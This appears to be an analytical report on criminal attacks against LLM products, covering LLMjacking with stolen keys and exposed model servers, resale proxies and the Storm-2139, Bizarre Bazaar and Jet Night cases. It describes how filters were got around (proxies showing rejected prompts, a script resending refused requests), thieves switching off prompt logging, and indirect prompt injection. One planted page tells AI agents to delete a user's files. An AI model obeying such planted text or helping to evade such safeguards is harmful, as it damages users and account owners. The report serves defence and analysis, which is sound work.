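# How cybercriminals target products built on language models, and what this means for defending them

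## What criminals can want from an LLM product, and how their interest is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, and can therefore answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Most people use LLMs through products such as a shop's customer-service assistant, a coding tool or a search box for a company's files, which combine the model with other software. These products hold passwords, customer records and other things that criminals have long known how to sell. They also hold paid access to the model, which the owner pays for each time someone uses it.

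*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM-based system broadly, as the software components that together put a model to use. These can include user interfaces, databases, modules that process input and output, and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another. The paper distinguishes running systems partly by how text reaches the model. In a chatbot, the user controls what the model receives. In an integrated application, software turns the user's input into a query. In an AI agent, the model plans several steps and calls tools to carry them out.

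### One request, from the customer to the model and back

Take an invented online shop whose assistant can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer logs in and asks where a parcel is.

The customer's browser holds a session token, a string that proves to the shop that this person has logged in. Infostealers, malware that collects passwords, session tokens and keys from infected computers, copy such tokens, and whoever holds the copy may be able to enter the account without a password. Others misuse the chat window itself by getting a support chatbot to write code, which Google's researchers class as low-level resource theft, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). They may also try a jailbreak, input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, describes two protections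 against this: alignment, which developers train into the model, and guardrails, which restrain it while it runs.

The shop's application now combines the question with the shop's standing instructions, the earlier messages and often some documents it has looked up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can write into one of those documents can attempt indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model will read, in order to change what it does for its user. In the shop's case, the attacker might put the instructions in a product review. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that the attack may need no input from the user.

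The application sends the text to an AI gateway, software that routes an organisation's requests to several model providers and stores the API keys for them. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a provider's service and charges the key's owner. A gateway holds many such keys, often alongside keys unrelated to AI. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports a key-collecting program that targeted a decoy gateway and looked for credentials for the payment company Stripe as well as for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some developers instead send their requests through a relay (or API router), a third-party service that passes them on to the providers, sometimes using stolen keys. The relay's operator can read everything that passes through it unless the sender has encrypted the text so that only the provider can read it.

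LLMjacking is the unauthorized use of a model through stolen credentials or an exposed endpoint, at the owner's expense. The provider runs the model, which is called inference, and usually bills by the token, a word or part of one. If the provider is a cloud company, a cloud credential (a key or access token for a cloud account) often gives access to the account's models along with everything else in it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Google's researchers compare LLMjacking with cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on other people's machines. A hijacked model account can run up a large bill within hours, whereas cryptojacking drains resources gradually.

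Some organisations run a model on their own servers instead of using an outside provider. If such a server answers anyone on the internet, criminals can use the model without stealing a key. Hammouchi and Lenzini trace this exposure to the software's design. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network and leaves the operator to add protection. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a count of 152,137 reachable Ollama endpoints, accumulated over 362 days.

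The model itself also has value. In 2025 Google blocked repeated attempts to copy the behaviour of its Gemini models by querying them through the API. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* attributes these attempts to private companies and researchers, so they are mostly an intellectual property matter. Firms that have trained their own models face the more familiar threat of extortion. SiliconANGLE, citing Google's findings, reports that extortionists stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

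The model's output returns to the shop and may be a request to use a tool, for instance to look up the order or pay a refund. Many products connect tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The agent acts with whatever permissions the shop gave it, and an attacker who manipulates the agent can use those permissions. After the customer gets an answer, the shop stores the conversation. People type addresses, complaints and sometimes passwords into chat windows, so the stored conversations may reveal more than the order database, and an attacker can steal them by ordinary means.

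The attacks Google has observed mostly target the components around a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers targeting software libraries, connectors and add-on skills, but judges the leading models themselves "highly resilient to direct compromise". Google sells one of those models, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that they are resilient.

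### Crime against AI products and crime with AI

Security reports often put two subjects under one heading: crimes committed with AI, such as using a model to write a phishing email, and crimes against AI products, such as stealing the key to a paid model account. Only the second is the subject here. Google's May 2026 report has one part on "AI as a Tool" and another on "AI as a Target", but other reports mix the two. Cisco Talos devotes most of its survey to what criminals do with LLMs and only a short part near the end to attacks on models and their users. The Google findings that Mitchell (2026) summarises in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* range from attackers' own agents to the theft of paid AI access. A rise in "AI-related attacks" in such a report could come from either subject, so it is little help in deciding whether to guard the gateway.

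Jailbreaks are hard to classify as either attacks on a product or ways of using it to harm others. Someone who jailbreaks a public chatbot from his own account and uses the result to defraud a stranger has broken the product's rules, but the stranger bears most of the harm. The cases that matter for defending a product are those in which its owner or users lose something.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* suggests that attackers steal access to models because they want them for their own work and the best ones are expensive. The article also relays a Google case in which an intruder used hijacked access to run their own agents, and installed a backdoor that queried an LLM to reason through instructions before it executed commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group also raises the possibility that an intruder could use a company's internal models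 to find and collect its sensitive data. The bill for stolen inference may be a poor measure of the damage, since some of the harm falls on whoever the thief attacks next.

### What the attackers are after

Moia and colleagues write that cybercriminals target LLM-based systems to abuse models, steal sensitive data or disrupt services. LLMjacking and the hijacked support chatbot are examples of abuse. Theft covers keys, conversations, customer records and proprietary models. Disruption means the product stops working, or becomes too slow to use or too expensive to run.

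The scheme is useful for sorting cases, but the review started with it rather than deriving it from the papers. The review followed a standard protocol for systematic reviews. A keyword search in four literature databases gave 2,217 references, of which 214 were duplicates. Moia and colleagues ruled out another 1,567 by title and abstract. They read the remaining 436 in full, dropped 199 as thin or only loosely relevant, and set aside 81 that were themselves reviews, which left 156. Following up citations added 42 more, for a total of 198 papers, each proposing an attack, a defence or both.

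That selection covers a wide range of possible attacks but doesn't indicate how often criminals use them. Researchers publish attacks that are new or work surprisingly well, so a journal would not publish a case of a thief finding a working key in a public code repository. Leaked keys could cause nearly all the losses even if there were fifty papers on one kind of jailbreak and none on leaked keys. The severity levels that the review assigns to threats don't indicate how often criminals carry them out either.

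Agents add another goal, payment fraud. Once the shop's assistant can issue refunds, or a personal agent can buy things, a criminal who manipulates it may get money directly, without having to resell data or rent out model access. Payment fraud would be an odd fit under abuse of models, since the loss has little to do with the price of inference and depends almost wholly on what the agent is allowed to pay for, to whom, and with whose approval.

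A single incident can also fit several goals. Stealing an API key is data theft, using it is abuse of a model, and using up the account's quota stops the owner's product from answering customers. Elzer and colleagues note that unauthorized use produces a bill on a cloud model but slows the service down on the owner's own machine. The thief may prefer to avoid such disruption because it exposes him. This report classifies later cases by what the attacker stood to gain, which often has to be inferred from the evidence.

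### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody has a complete count of attacks on LLM products. The available evidence comes from decoys, investigations of break-ins, monitoring of criminal forums and scans of the public web. These sources count different things (requests, intrusions, adverts and pages, respectively), so their totals can't be compared to rank the threats.

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to record attacks. Since it has no legitimate users, every visit is at least suspicious. Elzer and colleagues built one that imitates Ollama but runs no model, placed four copies in a commercial cloud and a university network, and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days, from June to September 2026. Of the requests, 79 percent were only for information about the service and the models on it, and a single address sent 63,690 of them. Some of the traffic came from services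 such as Shodan and Censys, which index the internet for researchers and the public, so Elzer and colleagues do not treat all of it as malicious. They also recorded real attempts at exploitation, including attempts to install cryptocurrency miners.

The great majority of inference requests to the decoy were trivial prompts, such as sums or words to repeat, probably sent to test whether a model would answer. The decoy had no working model, so it could not show what the visitors would have done with one.

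A honeypot attracts only people who are looking for what it imitates. Hammouchi and Lenzini make this point about their own decoy, which ran on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests. Visitors to its imitation of Ollama mostly asked for small open models, and they warn that this partly reflects the choice of decoy, since tools that search for Ollama are already set up for such models. Their system also imitated the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and could recognise canary credentials, which are planted keys with no legitimate use that raise an alarm when someone tries them. Nobody tried one, a result they call "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world" because the keys were not yet circulating where thieves might find them. Skilled attackers can also unmask this type of decoy by asking a question that takes reasoning,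 so it gives at best a lower bound on their activity. It can't detect tampered software packages or what happens inside a victim's network. Honeypots will also miss most LLMjacking if most of it is done with keys stolen elsewhere and used at the real provider.

Incident responders have evidence closer to actual losses. Mandiant, the Google company that firms call in after a break-in, can often reconstruct how the intruder entered, which credential they used and what the victim paid. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant's findings of November 2026 draw on work across several cloud and LLM providers, with victims in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Europe may be missing only because no European victim in this set of cases called Mandiant. The firm's annual *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) rests on more than 500,000 hours of investigation,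 but Mandiant states that the figures come from its own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. This kind of evidence leans toward large companies and large bills. It leaves out small developers who find a strange charge, cancel the key and dispute the bill with the provider themselves, as well as owners who notice nothing. Help Net Security, for example, describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts.

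Forum monitoring means reading the places where criminals advertise, complain and recruit, and sometimes posing as a customer. It can show what sellers offer, at what price, and how the offers change, but not whether the goods exist. Cisco Talos tried to buy access to FraudGPT, which was advertised as a criminal LLM with many features. After some negotiation, the seller supplied a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a way past the login page. Talos concluded that he had no working product and was robbing his customers, and several of them confirmed it. FraudGPT is an example of crime committed with AI rather than against AI products, but adverts for stolen keys and accounts don't prove that the goods exist either. Forum monitoring can also miss private deals, because they leave no public post to count.

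The fourth kind of evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, where an attacker leaves text on a web page for an AI agent to read. Google's researchers searched page snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false hits, as SecurityWeek describes. Google (2026) found a great many false hits, because the same phrases appeared in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine tricks and some malicious text.

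A scan like this counts attempts, but it can't show whether any agent read a page or obeyed it. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, one group of pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to work. The search also left out social media, and an archive of public pages contains no private emails or shared documents, which an attacker with a particular victim in mind would probably prefer. A search for known patterns can also miss new ones.

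Many of the organisations that publish this evidence sell defences. Google sells cloud services, models and Mandiant's services, and the page that carries Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also advertises Mandiant's services. Cisco sells security products. The honeypot studies from Luxembourg and Denmark come from universities, which don't have that commercial interest. This interest doesn't make the vendors' figures false, and often nobody else has the data, but it does affect which figures reach the headlines. For example, the "$1 million" in coverage of the November report is the top of a range and doesn't indicate the typical loss.

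The four press accounts from Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine, TechRadar and Sugue all cover the same Google report, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. They also differ on how quickly losses build up. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the researchers as putting the fastest losses at more than $100,000 in a single day, while TechRadar reports bills reaching six digits in six minutes.

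## The first LLMjacking cases and Operation Bizarre Bazaar, 2024 to January 2026

Reports of LLMjacking have included alarming daily cost figures since the first published case. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described that case in May 2024 for Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term. Other vendors still repeat Sysdig's estimate of $46,000 a day, although Sysdig calculated the figure and reported no actual bill.

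### From an old website flaw to a pool of model accounts

The intruders first broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building web applications. The flaw was catalogued in 2021 and has nothing to do with AI. They copied cloud credentials from the system and used them to enter a cloud account. From there, according to Sysdig, they tried to access Anthropic's model Claude through Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for renting models.

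The intruders first tested whether their credentials gave them access to Claude. Sysdig found the script behind the requests, which could test credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Google's Vertex AI. On Bedrock, the intruders sent a deliberately invalid request. Credentials without permission to use the model would have produced an "access denied" error, while credentials with permission produced an error about the invalid request. This test doesn't show up on the owner's bill, but AWS logs the failed call, and Sysdig published a detection rule that looks for this kind of error.

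The intruders also checked whether the account logged prompts. The standard AWS activity log shows which model someone called, but not the prompt or the answer. The owner has to switch on a separate log to keep those.

Sysdig inferred the plan to resell access from evidence of OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that relays users' requests through a collection of model accounts. The script referred to the program, and a client identifying itself as the program tried to use models with the stolen credentials. The proxy adds the keys to the requests, so its customers never see the keys and can't copy them. The program's stated policy is to refuse AWS keys from accounts that record prompts, which would explain the check.

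None of this proves a sale, because Sysdig reported no buyer, price or payment, and a group of friends could share stolen keys in the same way. Sysdig also mentioned another possible motive, extracting a model's training data.

### How Sysdig got to $46,000 a day

The estimate rests on AWS's prices and usage limits for Claude 2 at the time. A thousand input tokens cost $0.008 and a thousand output tokens $0.024, and Sysdig used the average of the two, $0.016. The limit was 500,000 tokens a minute, which Sysdig applied to each of four AWS regions (the separate geographical areas in which AWS runs its data centres):

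- 500 thousand tokens × $0.016 per thousand = $8 a minute
- $8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours = $11,520 a day in one region
- $11,520 × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

To cost the owner $46,000 a day, a thief would have to run at the limit every minute, in all four regions, without anyone stepping in. Sysdig called this a worst case. The figure also assumes an even mix of input and output tokens. With input tokens alone, it would be $23,040, and with output tokens alone, $69,120. A chat program usually resends the whole earlier conversation with each new message, so long chats contain far more input than output. A thief who used the full quota for chatting would therefore probably have cost the owner less.

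In September 2024 Sysdig raised its figure to more than $100,000 a day. It reasoned that Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model, could cost two to three times as much, which would raise the old maximum to roughly $92,000 to $138,000. It did not publish a new calculation with new prices and limits.

These figures are still somewhat useful to an account owner because they show the most a thief could spend under the account's limits before anyone noticed, and halving the limits would halve that amount. They don't show what a typical victim loses. Investigators documented real bills only later, in intrusions in 2026.

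### Who was using the stolen models

Sysdig continued to monitor how thieves used Bedrock access after May. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that it detected more than 85,000 requests over several months. There were normally a few hundred a day, but 61,000 arrived within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July.

Sysdig reports a tenfold rise in requests in July and presents it as a sign that LLMjacking was spreading. But the two bursts make up about nine-tenths of all the requests, and a single script or one busy proxy could have produced either of them. Sysdig also reports that the number of internet addresses taking part doubled over the first half of 2024. It counted addresses that used a single set of credentials, so the doubling may only show how widely that set had spread.

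About 95 percent of the prompts were for role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character in a story or game. Most of these conversations were sexual. Popular role-play programs such as SillyTavern supply only the interface, so users have to connect their own model account, and the cost of long conversations with an expensive model adds up. Sysdig describes a market that has grown to meet this need, using paid accounts, free trials and stolen credentials. People usually share the access through reverse proxies like the one in the May case, and SillyTavern has a setting for connecting to one.

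The remaining uses included getting help with a puzzle to earn a perfect score and extracting text from images, mostly of adult content. One thief asked a model to write a script that would send Claude many requests at once and start again whenever the reply looked like a refusal.

The 95 percent figure has two weaknesses as a measure of demand. Sysdig could read prompts only where prompt logging was on and the thief had not checked for it, so the sample leaves out more careful thieves, who may have had more serious crimes in mind. The figure also counts prompts rather than people, and a role-player might send hundreds of messages in an evening, while someone who wants a piece of malware might need a few dozen in total. Even so, most of the recorded use was entertainment that people didn't want to pay for or that the provider wouldn't allow, which makes it hard to conclude that other hackers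 were the main users of stolen models.

Besides people put off by the price of legitimate access, Sysdig lists two groups of buyers in this market: those whom a provider has banned and those in countries under sanctions. Its evidence for the second group is one well-documented case. A user pasted in a description, in Russian, of a university project to build a chatbot that would give students their timetables and grades. Names in the text allowed Sysdig to place the user at a university in Russia, where companies such as Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig believes the student reached Claude through a bot hosted outside the country. It saw many other prompts in Russian, but the language alone doesn't show where a person lives. Sysdig gives no comparable case for banned users.

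Thieves also changed their methods between May and September. In the first case they used models that the account's owner had already enabled. By September some were enabling more models themselves, which AWS customers can do by submitting a request or a short form. Some no longer avoided accounts that recorded prompts and instead switched the recording off. When AWS introduced a new way of calling models, attackers were using it within 30 days, and an alarm set only for the old type of call would have missed them.

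### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Other buyers of stolen access wanted images that Microsoft's filters were supposed to block. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Microsoft does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all of them. But in a blog post about the amended complaint, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft wrote that the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources. That may be true of only some of the keys. The complaint also says that at least one defendant had been active on a website that traffics in data from breaches.

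The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, offered a service that required no technical skill. Users typed a description of the picture they wanted into a form, and the program sent it to a reverse proxy. The proxy forwarded the request to Azure under a stolen key, saved the image on a rented server in Virginia and sent the result back. The proxy software had the same name as the one in Sysdig's first case. The program also showed when Microsoft's filter had rejected a description, which, Microsoft alleges, helped the group work out how to get around the filter. It could also remove the hidden data that marked an image as the product of Microsoft's service.

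Microsoft divides the members into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the pictures. It named four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The roles seem to have overlapped, since Microsoft shows the man in Iran as a provider in its diagram of the group but alleges in its complaint that he also controlled the source code of the image program.

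Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate pictures of celebrities. The people pictured were also victims of the theft, though they had no connection with the stolen accounts. The complaint also covers seven unnamed users. Three of them, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules and may just have wanted cheap access.

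The cost of the theft is unclear. Microsoft says its loss and the value of the stolen services each exceed $5,000, but that is the threshold in the federal computer crime law it sued under, so the figure is a poor guide to the real amount. The sender of an email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed much more, describing a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a group that had potentially stolen millions from Azure. Microsoft reproduced the email without confirming these numbers, and noted that several such messages came from suspected members trying to blame others.

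The case began on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft filed it under seal, and the court in Virginia allowed the company to seize a website the group depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, group members speculated in their channels about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft filed the amended complaint on 27 February and announced that it was preparing criminal referrals. To avoid complications with a possible criminal case, it dropped its claims against one defendant in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again.

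There is no sign of a judgment or an arrest since then, so the claims about what the defendants did remain allegations. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, gives the court-ordered seizure of domains as the outcome. The list mentions arrests or prison sentences for some other groups, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned any here too. Microsoft claims that the seizure cut off the group's income, but it publishes no figures to check this against.

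### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The intruders Sysdig described and Storm-2139 needed someone else's credentials, but a thief can use a model server without a login directly. To record who looks for such servers, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran a honeypot that imitated common mistakes in setting up AI infrastructure. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that the honeypot captured 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

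Their numbers are slightly inconsistent. The longer version of the report gives an average of 972 attacks a day over 40 days, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days average 875 a day. An average of 972 implies 36 days, so perhaps the honeypot was offline for four days, or Cohen and Fogel left some days out. Their shorter blog post repeats the 972 without giving the number of days. The difference doesn't affect the findings, but 875 is the safer figure to quote with the 40 days.

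The blog post gives the total of 35,000 attack sessions and then names Operation Bizarre Bazaar, as if all of them belonged to it. In the longer version, Cohen and Fogel say that the sessions came from several groups, and that by late January a separate campaign accounted for 60 percent of the traffic. They don't give a figure for Bizarre Bazaar, define an attack session, or explain how they separated attackers from research scanners.

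Bizarre Bazaar, as Pillar reconstructs it, worked in stages:

1. **Scanning.** Bots searched the internet for model servers that anyone could use, such as Ollama and vLLM (another program for running models), and for other AI services without a login. Public indexes such as Shodan and Censys list many of these.
2. **Validation.** Machines linked to the operation then tested the servers. They tried made-up keys of the sort that developers use as placeholders, asked which models were available and judged the quality of the answers. On average this happened two to eight hours after public scanning activity.
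3. **Resale.** A marketplace calling itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway" offered access to more than 30 LLM providers. It advertised on the messaging services Discord and Telegram, took PayPal and cryptocurrency, and, according to Cohen and Fogel, charged 40 to 60 percent less than the normal price.

The evidence for some of these links is stronger than for others. Pillar links the validation machines to the marketplace because their internet addresses belong to the same block at a Dutch hosting service with thousands of abuse reports. It identifies the operator only by an alias, Hecker, which appeared in a greeting on the marketplace's administration page. The connection to the scanners is based on timing. The delay of two to eight hours is consistent with an operator who reads the public indexes or one who runs his own scanners, and Cohen and Fogel leave both possibilities open.

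The honeypot also can't show where the marketplace got most of the access it sold. An exposed Ollama server normally offers open models that anyone can download, but the marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers. For models that run only on their makers' servers, it would have needed working keys or accounts, or an exposed gateway that held them. Pillar states that the marketplace had no legitimate authorization to resell, but its evidence covers the search for open servers, not the origin of the keys. Nobody outside the operation knows how much of the access came from servers like Pillar's decoy.

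Writing for Sysdig, Morin (2026) says in *LLMjacking* that the operation confirms the company's 2024 prediction that criminals would commercialize stolen access. The operation is good evidence of an organized business, but the change since 2024 may be smaller than it looks. Pillar calls this the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace, although Microsoft had accused four named people of reselling access to stolen accounts almost a year earlier, in a network that often offered several tiers of service and payment. Pillar adds evidence about the supply side, showing that a seller's machines tested an unprotected server for quality within hours.

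#### The separate search for MCP servers

By late January, a campaign searching for MCP servers accounted for 60 percent of traffic. An open MCP server may let a thief read a company's files, query its database or run commands on its machines, depending on what the owner has connected to it.

Cohen and Fogel attribute this probing to a different group and found no confirmed connection with the marketplace. They believe the group was preparing to move further into victims' networks. That is plausible, but they describe only reconnaissance, and checking what a server can do doesn't show what the group wanted from it. Counting this traffic as LLMjacking would be a mistake, since the group may have had no interest in running a model.

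### How soon thieves try a leaked key

The operator of an exposed server may have a few hours before anyone seriously tests it. Someone who leaks a key has much less time, as two experiments with planted keys show.

Entro, a company that sells protection for keys and machine accounts, created working AWS keys and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and developer forums on Reddit, all places where developers leak keys by accident. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes in the fastest case. He doesn't state how many keys the average covers, so it is only a rough indication.

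As in Sysdig's first case, the thieves gathered information before trying to run any models. One checked how much the AWS account was spending, probably to judge how valuable it was. Another made nine requests to find out which models were available. The thieves then made hundreds of attempts to run models, all of which failed because Entro had given the keys permission to look up information but not to generate text.

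Cabra concludes that both bots and people were sending requests, because most requests were labeled as coming from programming tools and some as coming from the Firefox browser. The Firefox labels are weak evidence that people were involved, since a bot can easily label its requests as coming from a browser.

The September 2026 experiment recorded this kind of disguise. A security blogger had set up a small group of honeypots to hand out canary credentials for AWS. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who used six Google Cloud machines over six days to ask the honeypots for the files where AI coding tools and developers commonly keep their keys. In each run, the operator used between 43 and 473 false identities, including those of the web crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use, so that a site owner might take the requests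 for harmless visits.

The system creates each set of canary credentials at the moment of the theft, so we can measure precisely how soon the thief tries to use them. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets, and ten seconds later it made 19 attempts to use the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took one credential and tried the same model ten seconds later. AWS refused every request because the credentials carried a rule that denied everything.

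According to the post's main text, the operator stole 52 credentials, not the 53 given in its summary. The post documents the ten-second interval only for these two dates, although the summary gives the impression that the operator tried every credential that quickly. hrbrmstr describes 20 attempts to run a model in all, so many of the stolen credentials may never have been tried on Bedrock. The two examples are still enough to show that the operator had automated the step from theft to test.

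hrbrmstr suggests that the attackers may have tried the cheapest model to check their access before reselling it, to get as much cheap use as possible, or to learn what else the credentials could open. The first explanation fits the earlier cases, in which thieves also tested access before using it, but because the requests were refused, they don't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing a tool.

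Entro's 17 minutes include the time a thief needed to find the key on a public site. The ten seconds include no such search, because the canary credentials went directly to a machine that was already requesting them. Changing the keys every night would have been too slow in both experiments. The thieves had working credentials, and only the limited permissions kept them from running a model.

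## Jet Night and other intrusions of 2026 that ran up model bills

In several break-ins in 2026, unlike in those experiments, the thieves had permission to run models or could grant it to themselves, and the account owners were billed. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant reported these cases on 2 November 2026. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transportation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the largest losses came to more than $100,000 in a day and $1 million in total.

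Google doesn't name the victims or say how many there were, as the French technology site Le Café du Geek points out in *LLMjacking : des clés d'IA volées sur GitHub*, so its report can't show how common such losses are. The evidence for growth is also thin. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told journalists in Warsaw that his team saw only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now sees a real ecosystem emerging, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. John Hultquist, of the same group, also spoke of significant growth in a Financial Times article that LB.ua's *FT* (2026) summarises. Neither gave a count. Some of the reported growth may be because investigators have learned to look for LLMjacking.

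### How the intruders got in

The intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential rather than a leaked model key, Help Net Security reports. These credentials included service account keys (which identify a program rather than a person), GitHub access tokens and the session tokens of logged-in users. Other intruders collected model keys from public code on GitHub, looked for exposed Ollama servers where they could install their own models or, in one case, exploited a flaw in the gateway software LiteLLM.

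A cloud credential is more useful to a thief than a model key because it may let him create more keys. In several of Mandiant's cases, the AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. Infor.pl concludes that a company with a cloud account can be a victim even if it doesn't use language models. Such a company has no reason to watch its model spending, although any spending would be a clear sign of trouble.

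The security company Fortinet investigated a simple intrusion on AWS, and Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reprints its account. Someone had leaked an AWS key that never expired and had full administrator rights. The intruder used it to create a new user, subscribed that user to one or more models through AWS's online marketplace, and ran them at the owner's expense. Fortinet doesn't say how much this intrusion cost and instead cites Sysdig's estimates. Computertrends' Czech article *Novým atraktivním cílem hackerů je výpočetní výkon umělé inteligence* later reported the higher estimate as the damage to a victim.

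Intruders also prepared to keep their access after the owner cancelled the first credential. Help Net Security describes backdoor accounts, one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. In another intrusion, the attacker searched the victim's data warehouse for database credentials and administrator passwords.

### The resellers that Google calls LLM Mixers

Google found that some groups specialise in breaking in to steal model access and others in selling it. It calls the sellers' services "LLM Mixers". These relays pool stolen access from many victims, measure each customer's usage and hide where requests come from. In one investigation, Google saw a group that stole access working with a separate group that sold it.

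The technology is much like the reverse proxies of 2024. But an intruder who supplies a mixer doesn't need to find customers or run a payment system, and the reseller doesn't need to know how to break into a company. In one case the attacker registered a web domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines, presumably so that it would look harmless in the logs. The attacker used the domain to pass the company's model access to a resale service, whose paying customers then used up the victim's quota.

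### What Jet Night's victim lost and what its customers paid

Jet Night is the mixer for which Google gives the most detail. It sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, supposedly with access to the most advanced models. Someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to models in less than eight hours, and the victim was left with almost $1 million in charges. Using the rounded figures:

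- $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call
- $1,000,000 ÷ 8 hours = $125,000 an hour
- $1,000,000 ÷ $60 = about 16,700 monthly subscriptions

Jet Night's supplier made about three times as many calls an hour as Sysdig recorded in its largest burst of 2024. Each call also cost about $2, which would have paid for 125,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, at the Claude 2 prices Sysdig used in its first estimate. Prices differ now, but calls this expensive probably involved long documents or AI agents, which send a growing record of their work with each step, rather than short chats.

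The first two results assume that the calls and the charges came from the same eight hours. Help Net Security reports them that way, but Infor.pl gives them in separate sentences and doesn't state that the whole bill came from that burst. Google's own summary mentions more than $100,000 in a single day, which is a surprisingly low figure if the case cost ten times as much in eight hours. If the bill built up over a longer period, the hourly loss was lower, and so was the price per call, because there would have been more calls. The comparison with subscriptions holds either way.

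Even at Jet Night's rate of $125,000 an hour, a bill would take 48 minutes to reach $100,000. The "six digits in six minutes" in TechRadar would require a rate of $1 million an hour, and none of the Google statements TechRadar quotes supports that.

Google infers from Jet Night's price that it can make a profit only with stolen keys. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250 a month. If a seller paid $2 for each call, a customer's monthly payment of $60 would cover 30 calls, and the seller would lose money on anyone who averaged more than one call a day.

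The price alone doesn't quite prove theft, because a seller could buy one subscription for $200 and share it among four customers for $240, or quietly supply a cheaper model than the one he advertised. Google found stronger evidence by connecting a supplier of stolen keys to the service. Jet Night also used Telegram to announce several outages. Google thinks these probably happened when victims found the break-ins and cancelled the keys, though ordinary technical trouble could explain some of them.

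The 16,700 subscriptions measure the victim's loss, not Jet Night's sales. Nobody outside the service knows how many customers it has. With a thousand, for example, it would take in $60,000 a month, about 6 percent of what this one victim lost, and would have to share that with whoever supplied the keys. A large bill therefore doesn't mean that the thieves made a lot of money. The business is still good for them, because they pay nothing for the tokens and have no reason to limit their use.

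### UNC6993 and the fake user group

UNC6993 is Google's label for a group it has not yet linked to a known one. The group got into a victim's cloud through a misconfigured service account key and then reached an AI API. According to Google, as quoted in TechRadar, the group then tried to create more API keys and switch on related services, and the charges quickly passed $100,000. "Quickly" could mean an hour or a week, so we can't compare the speed of this case with Jet Night's.

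UNC6993 also ran a fake website for people who wanted to join a group of LLM users. To join, visitors had to paste in data that, unknown to them, contained an active access token. The token let the thieves in without the password or the second proof of identity that many services require. Scanning code for leaked keys would not have helped these victims, because they pasted the tokens into the website themselves.

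Another intruder in Google's report signed victims' accounts up to pay-as-you-go contracts and chose the most expensive models. To get around limits on how fast each account could send requests, the intruder kept creating service accounts and deleting them soon after, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". Blocking any one of these service accounts would therefore have achieved little. The intruder also watched the billing pages to track how much the theft was costing.

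### An intruder who built an AI system in someone else's cloud

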